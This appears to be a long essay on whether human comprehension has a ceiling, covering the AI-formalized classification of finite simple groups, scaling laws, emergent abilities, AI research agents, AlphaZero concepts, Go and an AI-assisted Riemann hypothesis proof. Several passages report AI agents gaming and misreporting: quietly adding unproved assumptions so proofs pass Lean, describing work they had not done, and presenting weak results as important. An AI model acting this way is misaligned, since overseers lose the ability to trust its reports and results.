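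The proof classifying the finite simple groups had a gap until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it. Mathematicians had only partly dealt with one major case, and had never published that work. In *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs*, Aschbacher (2005) asked whether a very long proof is really a proof, since nobody can write one out without making mistakes. Even if each page had only a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, the chance of 15,000 pages without one would be about one in three million.

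In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete, computer-checked version of the proof. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Most of the errors they found in the published work were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions. Another 34 problems, about one for every 440 pages, were more noteworthy.

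The most serious error was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that mathematicians use this theorem to show that the list is complete. The theorem is true, but the 1986 proof depended on a false claim. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) that John Walter, who wrote the proof, had assumed that a certain operation on the groups in one family would lead only to groups in that family. The agents found that starting from a group called PSL₂(49) leads to PSL₂(7), which is outside the family.

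Axiom consulted two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and a theory Solomon had proposed in 1976 suggested another route. The agents then proved a new theorem to complete the repair. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter route that didn't need the new theorem.

### Whether a group can understand what no member does

Remmert and Waldecker describe the original proof as a huge number of papers that mathematicians checked one at a time but that are "difficult or impossible to understand as a whole." Dennett would say the community understood it anyway. He calls this "distributed comprehension," and thinks the ideal of the lone genius who has everything worked out misleads people into saying that only individuals can understand something.

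Several people do not collectively understand an explanation just because each of them knows part of it. Suppose one mathematician knows that every group with property A has property B, and another knows that every group with property B has property C. Until they talk, neither can conclude that every group with property A has property C, and it would be odd to say that the pair understands it. A hundred mathematicians form 4,950 pairs, far too many for everyone to keep up with everyone else, so a large collaboration also needs somebody to keep track of how the parts fit together.

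Gorenstein did this from the 1970s until he died in 1992. He could explain why the cases covered every possibility, even if he had not checked every step of every case. In 2011 four mathematicians published a 350-page overview, which Scientific American describes as the short version of the proof. So some individuals understand the whole proof in outline and others understand particular parts in detail, but only the community understands the whole proof in detail.

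The community's understanding also had more gaps than its members believed. For about 20 years they thought they knew why the list was complete, although a major case was unfinished. Walter's mistake stayed in the literature for 40 years. Each mathematician relied on results that others were supposed to have checked.

But once they knew about the mistake, the people and AI agents involved soon worked out that the theorem still held and how to prove it another way. None of the people needed to know the whole proof to do this. Comprehension includes being able to see what follows when something changes. By that test, the group understood something that no single person fully understood, which supports Dennett.

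The Lean version gives people certainty but adds much less comprehension. It has almost 2,900 lines for every page of the original, and reading it nonstop at one line a second would take about 500 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues provide an interactive map of the proof in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, which should help people find the parts they want to study.

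Early in the project, some agents also produced correct proofs of the wrong statement. They quietly added an unproved assumption to the statement they were working on, which made it easier to prove. 机器之心 compares this to proving that a bridge can carry heavy trucks by assuming that its piers are strong enough. Lean accepted the proofs because each step followed from the assumptions, and noticing the mistake requires knowing what the statement is for. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines.

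Someone who read 50 pages of the original proof a week would take almost six years to finish it. But if they forgot 1% of what they knew each week, they could never retain more than 5,000 pages, a third of the total. They could still check any step by looking up what they had forgotten in their notes.

Collaboration may not remove every limit on comprehension. A group can store more information and do more work than one person, but each member's working memory stays the same size. A hundred people who can each hold four chunks in mind are not equivalent to one mind that can hold 400. If an explanation made sense only to a mind that could hold all of it at once, adding more people wouldn't help.

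### Whether new understanding is getting more expensive

Max Planck, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, thought that every advance in science made the next one harder. If he was right, this growing difficulty may slow the growth of human understanding even if people never reach an absolute limit.

As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have to learn more before they can add to it. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge, and it means they must either study for longer or specialize. In 2009 Jones reported that American inventors were getting their first patent at a later age, changing fields less often and working in larger teams. Suppose a career lasts 45 years. If learning a subject well enough to add to it takes 10 of those years, 35 are left for research, but if it takes 20, 25 are left. Researchers can shorten the training by each learning half the subject,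 but then no one knows all of it.

Some of these trends could have other causes. People might start later because employers ask for more qualifications, and teams might grow because email makes collaboration easier. Even if Jones is right, the burden can become lighter. Students don't have to repeat every historical mistake, and a good new theory can replace many separate facts.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured the slowdown more directly in 2020 by dividing the rate of progress in various fields by the number of researchers in each. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years. After 130 years at that rate, keeping economic growth steady would take about 1,000 times as many researchers.

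Critics have questioned what these figures measure. Doubling the transistors on a 1971 chip with 2,300 adds 2,300, while doubling them on a chip with 2 billion adds 2 billion. So each researcher now contributes a smaller percentage increase but far more transistors. In 2025 Teresa Fort and colleagues found that researchers at American companies were producing more patents each, and concluded that slow growth doesn't show that ideas have become harder to find. Patents vary in quality, so this doesn't settle the question. More importantly, neither economic growth nor the number of patents measures comprehension. A company can improve a product without understanding why the change worked, and a discovery that explains a great deal may never make money.

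How much work an advance takes also depends on the tools available. The Chinese journalist 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that 15 people once spent six years putting one theorem from the classification into a form that a computer could check. In 2026 a team led from Tsinghua University used AI to do the same for that theorem and three others in about seven months. Less than three months later, Axiom had finished the entire classification. New tools can therefore speed up a slow subject again, at least when the task is to check a proof. But they haven't made people read any faster, and a student who wants to know why the list of groups is complete still needs years of work.

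## Whether larger AI models comprehend more

Engineers can make an artificial neural network ten times larger and see what it learns, which nobody can do with a chimpanzee's brain. They build the same design at several sizes, train each version on similar text and compare the results. A network's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strengths of its connections. Energy and wiring don't limit this size in the same way they limit the size of brains. If comprehension grows with the size of a mind, the growth should be easiest to see in networks. However, engineers mostly measure how well networks predict, which is not the same as how much they comprehend.

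### How prediction improves with size

During pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If it always gives the right token a probability of 10%, its loss is 2.3. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 100% it is zero.

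A scaling law is a formula that relates a network's loss to its size, its data or the computation used to train it. *Scaling Laws*, an online guide, explains that when loss is plotted against any of these on logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, when the models had plenty of data. Since 10^−0.076 is about 0.84, using ten times as many parameters cuts the loss by 16%, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many.

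Those figures are now out of date. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers had been training large models on too little text, and proposed a new formula. With unlimited text, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34.

| Parameters | Predicted loss | Amount above 1.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.04 | 0.35 |
| 10 billion | 1.85 | 0.16 |
| 100 billion | 1.76 | 0.07 |
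| 1 trillion | 1.72 | 0.03 |

The formula has a floor of 1.69 because text is never completely predictable. Most sentences could continue in several ways, and no mind could be certain which one the writer chose. Prediction therefore approaches a limit as models grow, but comprehension may not, because a small improvement in prediction can make a large difference to what a model can do.

### Why abilities can appear suddenly

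The 13-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the 175-billion-parameter version got about 80%. According to the 2020 scaling law, the larger model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, should have been only about 18% lower. Jason Wei and colleagues later called such abilities "emergent" because smaller models lacked them and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from those models' scores.

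Simple arithmetic can explain a jump like this. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and it gets each step right independently with the same probability. Its chance of finishing the task is that probability raised to the 20th power.

| Reliability per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | almost 0% |
| 80% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
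| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Testing only whole tasks would show almost no change between 50% and 80%, then a rapid rise between 90% and 99%. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many emergent abilities come from this kind of scoring. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, the sudden jumps became smooth improvement.

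People who think emergence is real can answer that a nearly correct sum is still wrong, and that a model which can finish a task is more useful than one which can't. Both sides are right about what they are measuring. But the dispute about ceilings depends on whether the smaller model was missing something, and in the table it wasn't. A model that is 90% reliable at each step finishes the 20-step task about once in eight attempts, so it can overcome its limit by trying again. At 50% it would need about a million attempts, which in practice is hard to distinguish from a ceiling.

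Noticing mistakes can greatly improve a model's success on long tasks. If a model that gets 90% of steps right could always tell when a step had gone wrong and retry it once, it would get 99% right, and its success rate on a 20-step task would rise from 12% to 82%. But this calculation assumes that the model has some chance of getting each step right. If one step requires a concept that it can't form, it will fail the task however reliable it is on the other 19. The claim that the human brain limits comprehension amounts to saying that some explanations contain such a step for us.

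A sudden jump in a network's score can also hide gradual learning. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7. It first memorized its training examples, and much later it abruptly began to get new sums right. The researchers looked at its parameters and found that it had been building a general method, based on trigonometry, well before its score on new sums jumped. The network trained for longer rather than growing larger, but the result shows that better prediction can come from replacing memorized answers with a method that works on new cases. Having such a method is one part of comprehension as defined here, though this network couldn't explain anything.

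### What loss leaves out

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that loss tracks the main source of progress in AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the field's various methods mostly use intelligence that comes from training a predictor, or equivalently a compressor, on a very large amount of data. Prediction might require some understanding. For example, there are too many possible multiplication problems to memorize, so the best way to predict what comes after "4,738 × 2,916 =" is to multiply.

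OpenAI also published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain analyzed them for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after.

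A power law on its own predicts a slowdown, since each tenfold increase removes the same percentage of a smaller loss. But the graph plots loss against release dates, not sizes, so it can't show how much of the acceleration came from larger models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the gains from two years of ordinary research then arrived all at once. The data also come from a small sample of OpenAI's own code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement, though the blog's author doubts this. I trust the direction of the trend more than the figure of seven.

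Even a perfect measurement of loss would miss a lot of what makes models capable. The same blog points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and could do far more. Most of the improvement came from later training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Similarly, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

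Kaplan, who led the 2020 research and is now chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Loss also shows a sharp break in 2026 that two broader measures of capability don't. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

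Loss is also an average over every token, and most tokens require little understanding. Suppose one token in 10,000 can be predicted only by following an argument. If a model went from giving those tokens a probability of 1% to giving them 100%, its loss would fall by 4.6/10,000, or about 0.0005. At the rate before 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by that much about every eight days. A breakthrough in comprehension could therefore barely change the loss, and a model could reduce its loss by more than this just by predicting commas better.

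A lower loss doesn't even guarantee more correct answers. For example, one model might answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly but give the correct answer a probability of only 60% in those cases. Another might answer 80% correctly and give the correct answer 99% in those cases. If both give the correct answer 40% when they are wrong, the less accurate model has a much lower loss, 0.19 compared with 0.55. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a related result for a common type of language model. If such a model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it predicts wrongly with very low loss.

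Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. So even if we knew a future model's loss, we couldn't tell from it what the model would comprehend.

### What a larger mind could find

Wolfram's essay on bigger brains describes what a larger network might gain. It starts from computational irreducibility, his term for when the outcome of a process generally can't be worked out except by following every step. Some processes have shortcuts. In one example, the first row of a grid is white except for one black square, and a square in any later row is black if exactly one of the two squares diagonally above it is black. Whenever the number of rows below the first is a power of 2, the row has just two black squares, that many places to the left and right of the starting square. You can therefore work out the row 1,048,576 below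 the first without filling in the million rows before it.

Another rule, made famous by Wolfram as rule 30, is hardly more complicated. Each square's color depends on the three squares above it. If the middle and right ones are both white, the square takes the left one's color, and otherwise it takes the opposite of the left one's color. The column under the starting square looks as patternless as a series of coin tosses, and Wolfram suspects that there is no general way to work it out much faster than row by row. Filling in a million rows means coloring about a trillion squares. Because the work grows with the square of the number of rows, a mind a billion times as fast could get only about 32,000 times as far in the same time.

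Wolfram argues that every irreducible process contains infinitely many "pockets of reducibility," features simple enough to predict. In rule 30, for instance, the outermost squares of the pattern are black in every row. Brains exploit these regularities, and science progresses by finding more of them. People form concepts for the useful ones. The word "rock" lets us ignore the details of a million different images. Since there are infinitely many pockets, a larger mind could always hold more concepts and build a more precise model of the world, but it still couldn't shorten an irreducible process.

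Researchers can find clusters in the patterns of activity inside an artificial network that correspond to features of its input. Wolfram says today's networks can easily have millions of these "emergent concepts," most of which no human language has a word for. But he asks whether they are useful anywhere else or are just incidental ways of compressing data. These concepts are pockets of reducibility, but such pockets can explain very little, as the black squares at the edge of rule 30 do.

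More concepts also don't have to mean more words to learn. People can chunk tigers and lions together as big cats, and if something is true of all big cats, they need to learn it only once. Wolfram's argument therefore gives a reason to expect comprehension to grow with size, but not to think that any particular concept a larger mind had would be beyond humans. A concept would be beyond us only if chunking couldn't make it manageable. Wolfram thinks a bigger brain might look incomprehensible to us, but that our ideas about computation would still let us say something meaningful about what it does.

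### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Chaotic processes limit every mind for a different reason. Tiny errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. A simple example is a number between 0 and 1 written in binary, such as 0.1011…, with a rule that deletes the first digit after the point at each step. Anyone can understand the rule, but a person who knows only the first 20 digits can't predict anything about the number left after 20 steps, because every digit they knew has been deleted.

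A larger mind with better instruments would do only slightly better. Making the measurement ten times more precise adds only about three more steps, and a million times more precise adds about 20. In weather forecasting, if small errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a forecast by about 20 days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real gain would be smaller, because errors at very small scales grow much faster. He also argued that detailed forecasts may have a limit of a few weeks, however good the measurements are.

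Chaos limits prediction rather than comprehension. Meteorologists can't forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year, but they can explain why they can't, and what would happen to the climate if the Sun were dimmer. If a greater mind couldn't forecast that afternoon either, chaos doesn't give it an understanding that humans can't reach. People who expect a superintelligence to predict the future in detail may be disappointed for the same reason.

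### Models that explain a concept but can't use it

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, often consist of exam questions written for people. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why the scores can be misleading. A few questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If models go wrong in ways that no person would, they could pass the exam without understanding the concept. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding," after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

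In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked, it said that the word didn't rhyme.

Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, the models failed about 40% of the time at each of two tasks, producing an example of the concept and editing one. When they had to judge whether something was an example, they got about 28% of the questions wrong, a score of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did best at judging examples but tied for worst at editing them.

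These are failures to comprehend under the definition used here, which requires applying an idea to new cases. But students also recite definitions they can't use, so a correct definition may be weak evidence of understanding even in people. All seven models were available by early 2025, and their failure rates don't show how often current models fail. The study still gives researchers a reason to test explaining and applying separately, because a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the other.

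### Tasks that no program can check

A similar gap appears in newer models that can prove difficult theorems. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. This is partly because developers train models with reinforcement learning, which needs a reward. A computer can check whether code runs or a proof is valid much more easily than whether a research question is worth asking.

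Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional money for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the unpublished papers' human authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

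The way the agents failed is more informative than their scores. Both proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, but tested them on small, artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as important findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Automated reviewers had pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

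If comprehension includes seeing what follows from a result, an agent that doesn't see that its experiment fails to answer the question lacks some comprehension. Still, two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Judgment also isn't quite the same as comprehension, since a person might understand a subject well and still be bad at choosing a research project or planning a week's work.

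Other tests with different designs give similar results:

- Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 15 follow-ups each to scientific papers, working in directions suggested by the scientists. None of the 135 met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent hadn't done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.
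- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.
- METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

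None of these tests shows a ceiling on comprehension, since most people would fail them too and several of the models already have stronger successors. They do show that a model can be far ahead of most people at mathematics but behind experts at deciding whether an experiment has answered a question, which makes it hard to place on Urban's staircase.

### Whether minds can be ranked at all

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think it is a mistake to picture intelligence as a staircase. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argue that there is no single correct way to combine those abilities into one number. Suppose one mind scores 9 at mathematics and 3 at planning, while another scores 5 and 6. The first wins by 12 to 11 if both abilities count equally, but the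 second wins by 17 to 15 if planning counts double. With thousands of abilities, there are endless defensible ways to weight them.

They expect AI to have "strange intelligence," with superhuman insight in some areas and errors in others that few people would make. A model may therefore be highly intelligent despite making a silly mistake. A high IQ score may go along with other abilities in humans, but it doesn't show that a model has broad abilities.

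Kelly similarly objected that intelligence has many dimensions, and the same reply answers both objections. Some comparisons don't depend on how the dimensions are weighted. A mind that does at least as well as another at everything, and better at something, ranks higher on any reasonable scale. Humans aren't ahead of chimpanzees at everything, but we probably are at nearly everything involved in explaining why things happen. So the steps Urban cares about might exist even if most pairs of minds can't be ranked.

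The human-ceiling claim requires only that some mind could comprehend one thing that no human ever could. That mind might be worse than us at almost everything else, so the claim doesn't depend on ranking minds. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, we can no longer picture a superior species two steps above us, but a ceiling is no less likely. Their view would most weaken the claim that comprehension rises with intelligence, because "more intelligent" would no longer have one meaning.

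Arle disputes the top of the staircase, arguing that intelligence approaches an upper bound. The scaling law with a floor predicts that a trillion parameters bring the loss within 0.03 of the best possible, but that is a limit on predicting text, so it doesn't show that intelligence has one. Even if intelligence has a maximum, it could be well above the human level. The same objection applies to Kelly's similar claim.

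Ability can also keep growing without limit while a score that measures it levels off. Reliability per step can never exceed 100%, but small gains near that limit greatly extend the tasks a mind can finish. A mind that gets 90% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about seven steps. At 99%, it has the same chance with about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, with about 693. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible on a graph of reliability. Arle's supporters could fairly answer that a longer chain of familiar steps isn't a new kind of understanding, and that people can also get through long chains by writing them down and checking each other's work. To defend the bound, they would need to show that it applies to what a mind can comprehend, and not just to a score that stops at 100%.

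## Whether people can learn what stronger machines discover

Machines that outperform people allow a more direct test for a human ceiling. If people are already close to the limit of what they can comprehend, they should be unable to understand some machine discoveries, however well they are taught. Chess, Go and mathematics suit this test because machines have made discoveries in them that the best humans had missed, and people can often confirm that a discovery works before they understand it.

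### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became much stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that human players lacked. They then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

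AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights on these numbers. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with one it rejected, and looked for weights that gave the preferred line a higher total at every step (or a lower one, if the plan was to avoid something). Suppose that at one step the numbers are 5, 2 and 7 on the preferred line and 1, 2 and 8 on the rejected one. A weight of 1 on the first number and 0 on the others gives totals of 5 and 1, so these weights separate the two lines. Many other weights would too, so the researchers chose the smallest set that worked, which leaves most weights at zero. They could then find other positions where the same weights separated a good line from a bad one, and use those positions as puzzles about the concept.

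Many of the concepts found this way were already familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them:

1. They searched positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones it had learned late.
2. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with its teacher on fewer than 20% of the puzzles. They trained it on some puzzles and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
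3. They tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always worked better. This removed 27.1% of what was left.

Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 survived the last two stages.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

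| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Those last five aren't necessarily concepts that people can't learn, because luck could explain the results. Suppose the lessons had raised the chance of solving each puzzle from 25% to 47%. With only four puzzles before and four after, a grandmaster's score would still fail to rise about 38% of the time. That would be about five concepts out of 13, the same number as in the actual results.

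The improvement is also uncertain. No grandmaster did both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between, so the later puzzles may just have been easier. The lessons may also have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, although Schut and colleagues think players this experienced do that anyway.

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to grasp. The natural move puts a bishop on a good central square, but AlphaZero first sent the bishop elsewhere and moved it to that square only after Black had chased it away with a pawn. This apparent waste of time draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defenses around Black's king. White can then give up a queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had stayed where it was.

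Anyone who can follow that explanation comprehends the move, since they know why it works and what would be different if the pawn hadn't moved. It is less clear whether anyone comprehends the concept. The same weights also selected a puzzle with a quiet queen move and a surprising pawn sacrifice, and the researchers admit it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmasters may have developed a feel for the concept that neither they nor the researchers could put into words.

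*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study, describes AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp." That conclusion is too broad because of how the study filtered concepts. If a teacher threw away every book that a bright student couldn't follow, and professors then understood some of the rest, that wouldn't show that professors can understand every book. The search was also limited to concepts that take the form of simple weights, so it would have missed any that AlphaZero represents in a more complicated way.

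However, some of the 97.6% of concepts that failed the teachability stage were teachable. The researchers attribute that figure to their rule for choosing a student, so earlier versions of AlphaZero may have already known many of the rejected concepts. The study shows that people can probably learn some of what a stronger machine has discovered, but not how much.

### What Go players learned from AI

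In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. AlphaGo estimated only a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose its most famous move, the 37th of the second game. A stronger version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, a year later. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke's reaction: "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go." A few months later, a newer version won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke, so that earlier version had also been far from perfect play.

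Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate a player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller difference meant a better decision. They found that human decisions improved significantly after programs became stronger than people.

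*Computers and chess masters* describes similar research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of Go players' decisions was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program like AlphaGo came out. Quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it leveled off about two points above where it had been. The gain matters because a player often makes more than 100 moves in a game. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

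People seem to have learned little just by watching the machine play, since AlphaGo's games against Lee had been public for about a year before the improvement began. Once players had a program of their own, they could analyze any position with it and see its replies to the moves they would have preferred. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. Better coaching or another general change therefore probably didn't cause the improvement.

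It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from understanding. Players can memorize good opening moves, because many games start in similar ways. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that professionals' moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017, and suggests that players may be copying the program's solutions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes the opposing argument from Shin's group that programs also help people reason better and be more inventive.

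Shin's group bases this partly on moves that had never appeared in a recorded game. After the new programs arrived, such moves became more common and tended to be better decisions. Players couldn't have copied them from earlier games, but they could have found them at home with a program and memorized them. Moves from late in a game would be better evidence, because by then the players have reached a position neither could have prepared. Researchers could also move one stone and ask a player whether the recommended move still works, since someone who had only memorized the move would have no way to tell.

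The leveling off isn't strong evidence of a ceiling either. Players must choose moves without notes or a computer, so they may understand a program's plan when they study it but be unable to work out a similar one during a game.

According to *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, games are a rare example of machine discoveries changing how people solve problems. Machines have now made a much bigger discovery in mathematics for people to learn from.

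### A proof that people could check before they could read it

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about where a function, now called the zeta function, equals zero. Apart from some zeros that are easy to find, he thought they all lie on the line of complex numbers whose real part is ½. These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are 50,849,235 primes below a billion, which is 1,701 more than the true number, 50,847,534. If Riemann was right, the error at a billion can't be more than about 26,000, and it can never grow much faster than the square root of the number you count up to.

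Computers have checked trillions of nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and all of them lie on the critical line. Most mathematicians therefore believe the Riemann hypothesis, which says that every nontrivial zero lies there, but nobody knows why it should be true.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Fukui explains in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) that Alpöge published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean, but no written version of the argument. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered all the mathematics around the proof.

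People could still find out quickly that the proof was correct. Lean accepts a step if it fits one of a fixed set of rules. For example, it lets a proof go from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B," whatever A and B are about. Dozens of people compiled the code within a day, and several independent programs checked it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof was correct and that it proved the right statement. Two tools were used to compare that statement with the version of the hypothesis that experts had already put into Lean's mathematical library.

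None of this explained why the hypothesis is true. Someone who checked all 17 million lines by hand might understand them no better than the person in the Chinese Room understands Chinese. Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why it is true. He thinks "methods only travel through minds," so somebody has to work out why the theorem is true before anyone can use the proof's ideas on other problems.

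That may no longer be true if it means human minds. On November 29, the mathematician Baiying Liu and Axiom Math independently released extensions of the result to many other number systems. They used the same general strategy but proved important parts of it differently. Liu used AI for drafting, reasoning and checking references in the full written proof discussed below. If AI does much of the work when a proof is extended, the extension is weaker evidence that people understand the proof.

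### What mathematicians have explained so far

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated map, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the theorem. The estimate is that a weighted count of the primes up to x can't exceed its expected value by much more than 1/√x.

If the zeta function had a zero with a real part of 0.7, R would swing by roughly x^−0.3. When x is 10¹⁰, that is 0.001, while 1/√x is 0.00001, and the ratio between them grows with x. The swings would eventually break the limit on R, so no such zero can exist. The same reasoning rules out every zero to the right of the line. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there can't be any to the left either.

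Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, limits R by measuring the same quantity in two ways. Leaving out many details, the first measurement gives at least A − e, and the second gives at most A − mR + e. Here A is a large number, e is a small allowance for error, and m is the number of steps in a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Together, these bounds mean that mR is at most 2e. Since the chain has about √x steps, R can't be much larger than 2e/√x. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of making the chain that long.

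Someone who follows this outline can work out what would happen if the chain had only about x^¼ steps and everything else still worked. The limit on R would be about x^−¼, which would rule out zeros with real parts above ¾ but not those between ½ and ¾. So even a short summary gives people some comprehension of why the proof works. But it doesn't explain why the two measurements are correct, which is most of the difficulty.

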